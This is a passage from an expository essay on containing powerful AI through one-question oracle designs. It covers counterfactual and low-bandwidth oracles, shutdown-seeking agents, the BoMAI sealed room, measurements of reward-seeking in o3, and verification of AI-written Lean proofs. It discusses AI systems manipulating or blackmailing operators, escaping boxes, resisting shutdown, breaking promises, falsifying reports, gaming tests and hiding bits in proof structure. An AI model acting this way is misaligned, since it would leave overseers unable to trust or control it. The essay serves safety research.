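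A range is more honest than either number alone, but it can be much less useful. In the startup example, the version of the rule that treats all three self-fulfilling forecasts equally gives a range from 0.1 to 0.9. The rule also takes f as given, so the system still has to predict people's reactions honestly.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to secure honesty through training. They write that earlier work on oracles tried to contain an existing superintelligence, whereas they want to train the contained system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after people use its answers affects that training run. Developers may add later events to the data for a new predictor, but they may not select a predictor because its answers had good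 effects. When several forecasts would each come true if issued, separate software chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect.

Under certain assumptions, Bengio and colleagues prove that

P(training gives a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well in training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. In a hypothetical case where R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The paper argues that R and C are small but doesn't measure them for a real system. The result also doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor. It does improve on the counterfactual oracle in one respect, because people can read every answer.

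### Waiting longer before opening the file

If the operators of the theorem run lock the answer away for a month after shutdown, they gain time to examine it, but they don't change what the system had reason to write. If the system cared only about its reward during the run, that reward was settled before the month began. If it cared about what happens in the world after shutdown, as people who write wills care about what happens after their deaths, it could write for readers a month away as easily as for readers the next morning.

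A delay changes the system's incentives only if it separates the reward from everything readers do. The counterfactual oracle achieves this by giving no reward for answers that people read, and an automatic proof checker does so by scoring the file before anyone opens it. Keeping the file in a safe for a month would not change the incentives further in either case. The wait may still help people make better decisions, for instance by giving them time to run a second checker or get over their excitement. But anyone who inspects the file by reading it may be the person a manipulative answer was written to influence.

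In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers almost exactly the one-question design, in which people look at a system's work only after shutting it down. Conitzer warns that the work might still be designed to trick them into reactivating the system outside its box. Even a system that cares only about what happens while it is running might do this if it thinks people might be looking early.

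Even a very small chance that somebody is peeking could be enough to distort an answer slightly. Suppose a counterfactual oracle has a 1% chance of an erasure event. Under the squared-error rule, changing its best forecast from 6 to 6.01 lowers its score by 0.0001 in an erasure event, or by 0.000001 on average. If it sees a one-in-a-million chance that somebody is peeking, and would gain 10 points from that person's reaction to the extra digit, the change gains it 0.00001 on average, which is more than it loses. One digit can hardly persuade anybody, but a long answer leaves room for many small changes. Operators can increase the average penalty for such changes by using erasure events more often, or remove the room for them by rounding the answer.

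### Making shutdown the goal

In the design described so far, people shut the system down whether or not it resists. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence from 2026 that AI systems resist shutdown when they have unfinished objectives. Some philosophers and computer scientists have therefore proposed making shutdown the system's goal.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People put obstacles in its way and remove them once it has done useful work. For example, they might keep the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack a code. If the AI develops dangerous hacking skills, it uses them to open the safe and switch itself off. People also learn from the shutdown that the AI has those skills.

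Conitzer develops the idea with two boxes, one inside the other. The inner box is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would let the system out of it. A simple shutdown button sits just outside the inner box, and the outer box, which is as strong as possible, surrounds everything. The system's main goal is to press the button, and if it can't, its secondary goal is to do the task people have given it.

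Conitzer shows that this would prevent people from ever creating a dangerously capable system if four things were true:

- Every dangerous level of ability lies above some lower level that is enough to escape the inner box.
- People test a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That system escapes the inner box and presses the button immediately.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

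Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. Operators who put a single question to a system far beyond anything they have tested would already have violated the second assumption. The fourth requires people to stop just when they have learned how capable their systems have become, but they might prefer to strengthen the inner box and try again.

A system that wants to be shut down may threaten people if that is the quickest way to make them switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious, because people who see such a system trying to seize power can let it shut down. That works only if they notice before the system has done the damage. Training might also teach a system to value pressing the shutdown button itself, so that it disconnects the button in order to keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that learns to value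 steps towards shutdown for their own sake, and stays on so that it can keep taking them.

The size of the danger these proposals address is disputed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the usual case for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown rests on assumptions that need more defence. It also argues that a better understanding of where resistance comes from would help people judge whether the precautions are worth their drawbacks.

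Giving the system in the theorem run a goal of being shut down would require changing the schedule. If the power always goes off after ten hours, the system can achieve that goal by doing nothing. The operators would have to shut it down as soon as the checker accepts a proof, and otherwise leave it running until the ten-hour limit. The system would then have a reason to find a valid proof quickly.

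But if the system wants to stay off permanently, it has a reason to care whether people start it again. They might do so if they find an empty folder, or if the proof impresses them so much that they want a second theorem proved. The system would then have a stake in how people respond to the file, which shutting it down before they read it was supposed to prevent.

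## The sealed-room design and caring only about the current episode

A system that cares only about reward in the current episode has no stake in what readers do later, even if they restart it. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe such a system, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). They prove, under stated assumptions, that it eventually has no reason to seek power in the outside world.

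BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, which means it acts, receives a numerical reward and learns which actions earn more. A very capable reinforcement learner could earn the maximum reward indefinitely by taking control of whatever supplies the reward and stopping people from interfering. Cohen and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour for a system that maximises reward. Their design is meant to prevent such a takeover from earning any reward.

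### An operator behind a locked door

Nobody is near the machine while it works in the theorem run, but BoMAI shares a sealed room with a human operator. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. At each step, BoMAI prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door unlocks, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0.

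The operator is there to judge work that no program can grade, such as a plan for a research project. Cohen and colleagues say the operator's presence is not a safety measure. For the theorem run, a proof checker could supply the reward, so the room could be empty.

The proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the boxes and a Faraday cage around the outside. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the hardware, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, explosives destroy everything and kill the operator. The paper puts this occupational risk well below a coal miner's or an astronaut's. It also rules out the operator signaling by blocking neutrinos, because a human body stops only about one every few years.

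### Why power outside would earn nothing

The argument uses a causal diagram. BoMAI's action affects the state of the room, which affects the reward. While the door is shut, no arrow leads from the room to the outside world. Between episodes, the operator can leave, so the room can affect the outside world, which can then affect the room in the next episode. Every path from an action through the outside world therefore reaches a reward only in a later episode.

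At step j of episode i, BoMAI picks the action that maximises

V = E( r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1) )

where r(i, j) is the reward at step j of episode i, m is the number of steps and E( ) is the expected value. The sum contains no reward from episode i+1 or later.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and BoMAI can earn 0.8 at each by doing its task, for a total of 8. It could instead work for three steps and then persuade the operator to leave and set it free. That plan earns only 2.4, even if BoMAI ends up controlling the planet, because the episode ends when the operator leaves. The counterfactual oracle avoids manipulation by earning nothing for answers that people read. BoMAI can earn reward for answers that people read because its reader cannot act on them outside the room until the reward is fixed.

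### The reward in the memory cell

The diagram describes how the world works, but BoMAI acts on its beliefs about the world, which it has to learn. Cohen and colleagues found a false belief that would invalidate the whole argument if BoMAI held it.

BoMAI might believe that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is whatever number a certain memory cell in the computer eventually holds. If the second belief were true, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside the room that later changed the cell. The sealed room would not prevent this, because the plan only requires the operator to leave as usual at the end of the episode.

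Experience cannot correct the mistake as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, because both beliefs predict exactly the same rewards and each new reward leaves the odds between them unchanged. The evidence is neutral in the same sense as davidad's inputs, but here the neutrality is dangerous. Cohen (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post that invited criticism of an early draft, admits taking months to notice this possibility.

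Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not guarantee safe behaviour. This also applies to the diagrams used to support the counterfactual oracle, because an oracle that misunderstood where its score came from could have motives that the diagrams do not show.

### Charging for memory

Since evidence cannot separate the two beliefs, the remedy has to act on the odds that BoMAI starts with. Its beliefs take the form of computer programs that predict what it will observe and what reward it will receive. Each program has a small store of ℓ memory cells that it can use at any time, and an unlimited store that it can use only between episodes. The initial weight of a program is proportional to

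β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1, so programs that need more memory during an episode start out less probable.

A program in which the reward depends only on the room has to keep track of only the room during the episode. It can work out what happened outside afterwards, when its memory use is unrestricted. A program in which this episode's reward depends on later events outside has to work out those events before it can output the reward, using only the small amount of memory available during the episode. It should therefore need more of that memory.

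If the program needs 20 more than its rival, and everything else is equal, it starts out about a million times less probable when β is one half, and 10²⁰ times less probable when β is one tenth. BoMAI plans with only the most probable program, so a program that remains less probable than its rival has no influence on what BoMAI does.

### The theorem and the assumption it rests on

Cohen and colleagues call a program benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions cause. Their space assumption is that any sufficiently accurate program that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than μ, a program that describes the world perfectly. Given this, they prove that

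lim(β → 0) P( there is an episode i₀ such that ν̂(i) is benign for every i > i₀ ) = 1

Here ν̂(i) is the program that BoMAI considers most probable at the start of episode i. In words, a severe enough penalty on memory makes it as close to certain as anyone likes that BoMAI will at some point settle permanently on benign programs. The proof has three steps:

1. With enough experience, the program that BoMAI plans with becomes accurate about the results of what BoMAI actually does.
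2. With a severe enough penalty, that program eventually needs no more memory than μ, with a probability close to 1.
3. By the space assumption, an accurate program that needs no more memory than μ must be benign.

A separate theorem shows that BoMAI is still useful under its safety restrictions. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses BoMAI's actions. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the chance that it hands an episode to the mentor falls towards zero.

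Almost everything depends on the space assumption. Cohen and colleagues ran a small empirical check of a looser version, that modelling a larger system takes more memory. They looked at ten simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test problems. For each task, they took the programs that scored above the median and found the one with the smallest neural network, judged by its widest layer. The smallest network was 20 units wide for a task whose state consists of two numbers, and 400 and 1,600 units wide for two tasks with 24 numbers.

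The trend supports the assumption only weakly. A task with three numbers needed 8 units, fewer than the task with two, and the fourfold gap between the two largest tasks suggests that difficulty matters as well as size. The people who built these networks also had no obvious reason to make them as small as possible. The authors claim only to have shown that the assumption can be tested. They say a better test would compare a task with another that contains it, which is closer to comparing a room with the world around it.

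David Krueger raised an objection in the forum discussion that seems to apply to the final version too, although it was aimed at an earlier draft that weighted programs differently. He suggested that a program could reuse its simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events, and won one of Cohen's small cash prizes for it. The operator knows a lot about the outside world, including what would probably happen after a phone call to a colleague. A program that predicts what the operator types already has to represent some of this knowledge, so it might need very little extra memory to predict outside events.

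The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for pointing out that a short program might simulate aliens who predict BoMAI's observations accurately. Such aliens could predict honestly for years and then give one false prediction to steer BoMAI. The final design penalises memory use during an episode but not program length, so a simulated civilisation could do most of its thinking between episodes without penalty. It isn't obvious that such a program would need more memory during an episode than μ does.

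The space assumption is more plausible when the AI's task is to prove a theorem. If the room contains only the prover and a proof checker, a program can predict the reward by modelling the checker. The checker is far simpler than a person and contains no information about the outside world that the program could reuse.

### What "in the limit" leaves unprotected

The theorem gives no value for i₀, so BoMAI might settle on benign programs after ten episodes or after ten billion. Until then, it may plan with a program that makes outside power look useful. The theorem also doesn't specify how small β has to be, but if β is very small, BoMAI needs more evidence before it accepts a complicated but correct account of the room.

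Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should quickly learn that it gets no more reward in an episode once the door opens, and that people could easily teach it this during the episodes in which the mentor chooses its actions. It should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans. That order is plausible for a system that starts with no knowledge, but a language model would know about people, computers and power long before its first episode in the room.

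The early draft handled the memory-cell problem differently, and Paul Christiano questioned whether its theorem needed any such remedy. He argued that a false belief loses credibility when BoMAI acts on it and the result differs from what the belief predicted. BoMAI can therefore act on such beliefs only a finite number of times, and it is safe after the last mistake. Cohen replied that the draft's setup was meant to make BoMAI safe for reasons that did not require dangerous behaviour along the way. Christiano doubted that it did, because many things other than memory could cause similar trouble.

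Christiano's argument shows that a guarantee about the limit is weak, since the theorem would still hold if BoMAI caused a disaster in episode 50 and behaved perfectly from episode 51 onwards. The theorem is especially weak support for a system that answers one question. To rely on it, the operators would have to run BoMAI through a long series of earlier episodes and let it keep what it learned, with people leaving the room after each one.

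BoMAI is also impossible to build as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a huge number of alternatives, then compare every possible sequence of actions. For an answer of just 100 bits, that means about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sequences. Cohen expects practical versions to use faster search methods, and accepts that researchers would have to check whether each one preserved the safety result. The paper compares BoMAI to minimax, an exhaustive game-playing method that long predates AlphaZero.

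### Answers that convince the operator

When a person supplies the reward, BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, but to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI would get more reward by saying no, because the episode ends if the operator leaves for the hospital.

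Wei Dai also objected to calling such a system benign, because it would hack the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could. Cohen had called the whole system benign in the first draft, and later changed the claim to "unambitious".

Cohen and colleagues consider wrong answers a tolerable failure because people can survive them and try again. A team that discovers a flaw in one proposal could use the next episode to ask BoMAI for the best case against a new one, and become better judges over time. This assumes that someone discovers the flaw before the proposal causes serious damage.

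The paper treats blackmail as a more serious concern. BoMAI could threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards, because it doesn't care what happens outside. According to the paper, BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This advice is sound, but an operator who didn't realise that BoMAI had influenced them would find it hard to follow. Replacing the operator with a proof checker would rule out flattery and threats, since its response depends only on whether the proof is valid.

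### Do trained systems care only about the current episode?

BoMAI is myopic because its designers wrote the formula for V into it. Instead of writing down a goal, developers of today's AI systems adjust many internal values until the system's behaviour earns a high reward, and several different goals could produce that behaviour. In one experiment, a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level during training.

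Scoring well in the current episode could likewise help a system gain influence later. A system that wants power next year has good reason to score well today, so that its developers keep it and use it. During training, such a system may be impossible to distinguish from one that wants only today's score.

The closest evidence is about reward-seeking, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is the automatic process that scores a model's outputs. Telling a model in the prompt what the grader rewards is a poor test of reward-seeking, because a capable model may recognise the test and do what it thinks the researchers want to see.

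The researchers instead changed what the model believed. They trained two copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards behaviour f while some other authority, such as the developer's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, other wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other wants f)

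where R is how often the model does f. A large positive gap means that the model sides with its grader.

Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that did not include safety training. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing its task.

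| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's by nearly 70. The pattern was similar in a second test, which tempted the models to falsify official reports. The models' tendency to side with the grader on harmless questions of coding style also grew during training, while their preferences among users, leadership and EU law changed little.

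These results show that training can make a model care more about its grader, but they do not show that it cares only about the current episode. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may want reward for its own sake, or may want the grader's approval to protect some other aim, such as gaining influence later. Their measure gives the same result in both cases. The difference is crucial for the one-question design because a model with a longer-term aim may write the file to influence its readers.

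A similar method could test myopia more directly. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that a harmless choice raises its reward in later episodes, and another copy to believe that the same choice lowers it. The choice would not affect the current reward. If the model is myopic, both copies should behave the same way, so a difference between them would be evidence that the model cares about future episodes. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence of myopia, because the copies might have failed to recall the documents they were trained on.

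### When training favours reward-seeking

Reward-seeking does not appear in every model that goes through this kind of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3 and found no effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The study was a project for a training course and used a model with a different training history, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that the kind or amount of training matters.

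One explanation is that varied training tasks favor reward-seeking. If a model trains on a hundred kinds of task, each with its own trick for scoring well, training strengthens each trick only on the tasks where it works, but it can strengthen the habit of working out what the grader rewards on all hundred. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simple mathematical model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. In this model, each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

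Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) turns such arguments into a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. Developers of a general-purpose oracle, which would need varied training, should therefore expect more of this pressure than developers of a prover trained only on theorems.

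Good behaviour alone cannot show whether a model is a reward-seeker. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. A model that sees a way to cheat but refrains because the grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking. Such a model would behave well in the theorem run as long as it thought the checker was reliable.

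Even a reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode could be dangerous during the run. Højmark and colleagues warn that, at the extreme, a reward-seeker might try to seize control of the process that assigns its reward. The proof checker would then be a target throughout the ten-hour run.

A model may also learn to care about something other than the current episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible apply equally to a wider family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. Some of these motives could extend past the episode. For example, a model that wanted its developers to select it over other versions would care what they thought when they read its answer, long after the checker had scored it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems that write expected test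 results directly into their code or play down problems in order to score well. A desire for a good score now and a desire to be selected later would explain this behaviour equally well.

### Goals with an end date

Developers could also try to give a system a goal that expires. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has explained that a machine might resist shutdown because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Davidad replied in a 2022 post that being shut down tomorrow doesn't stop it from fetching the coffee today.

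In the theorem run, the value of the system's goal might be 1 if the folder holds a valid proof at the end of the tenth hour and 0 otherwise. Nothing that happens in the eleventh hour changes that value, so the system would have no reason to resist shutdown at the deadline, leave a copy of itself running or persuade readers to start it again.

An AI that cares only about the current episode would still have reasons to seek power before the deadline, such as getting more computers to search for a proof. Even after finding one, it might spend the remaining time guarding the folder that holds the proof against a tiny risk of damage, because it values nothing else.

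An end date also makes the system indifferent to whatever it leaves behind. If it started another program at the ninth hour to help with the search, it would have no reason to stop that program before the deadline, and the program might keep running after the system shut down. For the same reason, BoMAI has no interest in calling off a threat.

Describing a goal limited to the current episode does not explain how to train a system to have it. If every training run ends at the tenth hour, a system that stops caring then will look identical to one that still cares but can no longer act. To distinguish them, developers would have to vary the deadline and check what the system does when it could affect events after the deadline.

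### A predictor with no goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, proposed "Scientist AI", a system designed to have no goals. One part of it develops theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. BoMAI does have a goal, though one limited to the current episode. Without any goals, Scientist AI would have no reason to influence its readers, whenever they read its answers. The same research programme later produced the theorem about honest predictors, which bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous one.

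The main objection is that people can easily turn a good predictor into an agent. They can ask which action would be most likely to achieve some goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. The predictor needs no goals of its own, because the people or software around it supply them. Companies that want machines to act for them would have a strong commercial reason to build such a loop.

This objection has less force against a predictor that answers one question and then shuts down, because there is no loop. But a user can still request a complete plan with that one question, and a plan the predictor rates as likely to succeed may be dangerous to carry out even if the predictor does not aim for it to succeed.

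A second objection is that training might produce hidden goals in a predictor too. In the 2019 forum discussion, Christiano considered whether this danger would be much smaller for systems trained to predict the world than for systems trained to act in it. Christiano would have bet against this at even odds but not at one to two, which implies a probability between a third and a half that the danger would be much smaller.

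## Limiting and checking the answer

Nobody can yet confirm that a trained system's goals are limited to the current episode, so operators may want protection that still works if those goals extend beyond it. Operators can make the answer so small that it leaves little room for influence, or have a machine check it before any person sees it.

### Picking from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a list L that people have written in advance. The list leaves out the message e, which would lead people to release the system, so the oracle cannot send it. In their example, L contains companies on a stock exchange. The oracle names one, people act on the answer, and a week later the oracle receives a reward ranging from 1 for the best-performing stock to 0 for the worst. People can read every answer, whereas the counterfactual oracle learns only from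 answers that nobody reads.

A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among 1,024 answers carries at most 10, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the system can also leave the folder empty, a yes-or-no question has three possible answers and carries up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

Armstrong and O'Rourke add that people may not need to explain how they will score the answer, because a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what they want. But this relies on the kind of inference about the people asking that a narrow question was supposed to prevent.

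For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest harmful message, and allowing only messages shorter than K. They give no method for estimating K, and it is hard to see what the method would be. Finding a harmful message of 200 bits would show that K is at most 200. Failing to find a shorter one would show only that the people searching hadn't thought of one, and the AI is much better than they are at finding such messages.

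K also depends on the question. If engineers ask whether a dam is safe to fill and the oracle falsely answers yes, the harmful message is one bit long. The number of bits measures how many possibilities an answer can distinguish, and this has little to do with how much people will do in response.

Chess gives a rough idea of how much a few bits can change. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) let a strong chess program choose a few moves for a weaker one. A single well-timed move raised the weaker program's average score from 0.51 to 0.71, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and two moves raised it to 0.822. If a typical position has about 32 legal moves, specifying one move takes 5 bits, and specifying when to play it in a 40-move game takes about 5 more. A hostile adviser could presumably do comparable damage with the same 10 bits. But much of the effect came from choosing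 when to step in, which people decide in the one-question design.

A length limit protects much better against persuasion than against wrong answers. Ten bits can encode only about two letters, which is too little to argue people into something they had not planned to do, such as releasing an AI. But the limit hardly protects people who have already decided to act on the answer if that answer is wrong.

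For that reason, operators would do better to examine the list of allowed answers than to guess K. For each answer, they can suppose that an enemy chose it and ask what would happen if they believed it. Checking two answers takes an afternoon, and checking 1,024 is tedious but possible. A rule that allows every message shorter than 20 bits permits over a million answers, which is too many to check, so the operators would again be relying on their estimate of K.

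### When naming an answer makes it right

Because people read what a low-bandwidth oracle writes, the answer can change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are top-answer-preserving, which means that the best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. In symbols, with R(o′) for the reward that answer o′ earns and o = ∅ for an oracle that stays silent,

argmax E( R(o′) | o = ∅ ) = argmax E( R(o′) )

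Each side picks out the answer on the list with the highest expected reward. On the left the oracle has given no answer, and on the right it has given one.

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, would earn 10, 6 and 2 if the oracle stayed silent, and the question is which will earn the most. If being named adds 1 to a company's profit, A comes first whichever name the oracle gives, and the question passes. If being named adds 5, the question fails. A is still a correct answer, but naming B raises B's profit to 11, above A's 10, so B is correct too. As with the self-fulfilling forecast of bankruptcy, the oracle can decide the outcome without being wrong. Any other aim it has, however slight, could then settle its choice.

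Questions about mathematics pass automatically, since no announcement can make a number prime.

### One bit from a proof

In the theorem run, a machine can check the answer. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) proposes starting with mathematics when building trustworthy oracles. It treats computer algebra systems, which solve equations and evaluate integrals, as primitive oracles for a single field. These systems compute results without proving them, whereas a theorem prover accepts only steps that follow from its axioms. Sarma and Hay want engineers to combine the two. They warn that a faulty mathematical oracle might be harmless by itself but dangerous inside a more general system, which could use hard-to-verify answers to carry out plans its user doesn't notice.

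In the past, producing a formal proof was often harder than doing the mathematics on paper. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives figures that show how much has changed. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and fills about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

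A provability oracle is an extreme version of the low-bandwidth idea. People choose a theorem, the system writes a proof, and an automatic checker displays 1 if the proof is valid or 0 if it isn't. The operators then destroy the proof without looking at it. They learn at most one bit, however long the proof was, and less if they could partly guess the result. If they gave the system a 20% chance of success, they learn about 0.72 bits on average.

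This bit is much safer than a simple yes-or-no answer from an oracle, which could be a lie either way. A provability oracle cannot produce a false 1 unless the checker is faulty. A 0 can be misleading, since an empty folder might mean that the theorem is false, that it has no proof from the chosen axioms, that the proof was too hard to find in ten hours, or that the system found a proof and withheld it. If people draw no conclusion from a 0, a hostile system can control only whether they learn that the theorem has a proof.

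### How much a readable proof can hold

Destroying the proof also destroys its ideas, which are often what mathematicians want most. Keeping it opens a far larger channel. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows how large that channel can be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, it had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of 300,000 lines.

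At an assumed 40 characters per line, and the two bits per character used earlier for compressed theorem statements, the sizes compare as follows:

| What people see | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| The checker's verdict | At most 1 bit |
| One of 1,024 listed answers | 10 bits |
| The 76,000-line proof | 6 million bits |
| The 300,000-line proof | 24 million bits |
| The 17-million-line proof | 1.4 billion bits |

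Most of those bits encode the mathematics, so they aren't all available for influencing readers. But the prover still has a lot of freedom. Two valid proofs of identical statements differ in length by a factor of more than 200, and even a proof of fixed length allows many choices that don't affect its validity. Twenty lemmas (small intermediate results) that don't depend on one another can appear in any of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so their order alone can encode 61 bits.

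If an independent system rewrote the proof, it would remove some of this freedom, because few of the first prover's choices of name, order and layout would survive. Claude worked on both versions of the Riemann proof, so rewriting did not provide this protection in that case, though none was needed.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly over months, so the proof did not come from anything like a sealed run. The case still shows that people can be confident in a theorem without having read its proof. The Lean community certified this proof within a day, although written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

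Within two days, Rubinstein had posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright, and lists what remains to be written up. If a system with doubtful motives had written the original, the people studying it this closely would be the most exposed to anything the system had put in it that was meant for them.

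### What a checker establishes

"Checked in Lean" can mean several things. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, advises people to ask whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that exact statement, and whether the proof exploits a fault in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the Riemann proof on all four counts.

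A computer can't check whether the statement is the one the operators intended. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean compiles the statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm in the theorem run, since the system could not prove the statement and the folder would stay empty. It would be worse if the operators accidentally assumed something impossible, such as a number that is both even and odd, because the theorem would then have a valid proof a few lines long and they might believe they had learned something important.

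The operators' task is easy when experts have already agreed on a statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis entered Mathlib, Lean's main library, well before the proof existed. The task is much harder in other subjects. One company's AI formalised the classification of finite simple groups, but the statement it proved depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When Xena's post appeared, its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. A group that wanted a new result about the safety of a program, for example, would probably have to write its own definitions and find its own mistakes.

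The one-question design at least has people write the formal statement. When an AI writes both the statement and the paper, the two may not match. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems for which OpenAI published Lean code in October 2026, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and concludes that the two do not correspond. A formal proof does not support a written argument that follows a different route. This does not undermine the formal theorem, but it matters if the system in the theorem run puts an English explanation beside its proof. The checker's approval would cover only the proof, while people would find the explanation easiest to read and most tempting to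 believe.

The checker itself can also be faulty. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean displaying a nonsensical proof as correct because of a bug that its developers have since fixed. The bug would have fooled someone relying on the display, although it was not in the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks each logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities guarded against such problems by running several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

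A Lean file is also a program, and compiling it can make the computer do things other than check the proof. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author first put the files in a sandbox, because code written by an AI could in theory delete everything on the machine. In the theorem run, the file could likewise harm a computer before anyone has read it, so the checking machine needs its own sandbox. The checkers of the Riemann proof worked from an inert export, a bare record of the logical steps, which protected them from any malicious code in the original files. Such an export also drops comments, though it keeps the names that the proof's author gave to each result.

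These precautions are easy to skip. Rubinstein reports that one of the checking tools had a built-in sandbox that the university's computers did not allow, so he checked the short proof with that tool unsandboxed. Someone else did sandboxed runs and got the same verdict. The check took five hours. If the operators wanted the result before the power went off, the check would use half of the prover's ten hours.

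Even a perfect proof checker does not check the prose in a proof's comments, so a valid proof can contain a misleading paragraph. It is safest to show people only the statement, which they wrote themselves, and the checker's verdict. If they also want the proof, software can remove the comments and replace every name with a number. The resulting text would be unpleasant to read, but it would also be a poor means of persuasion.

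### Answers that nobody can check cheaply

Many of the answers people would most like from a superintelligence have no equivalent of a proof checker. Software can confirm that a proposed drug is a possible molecule, and perhaps that it fits its target in a simulation, but finding out whether the drug is safe takes several years of human trials. Even then, a harmful effect might appear only after the trials end. A policy plan is harder still to check, because a country can try it only once and nobody will know how things would have gone without it.

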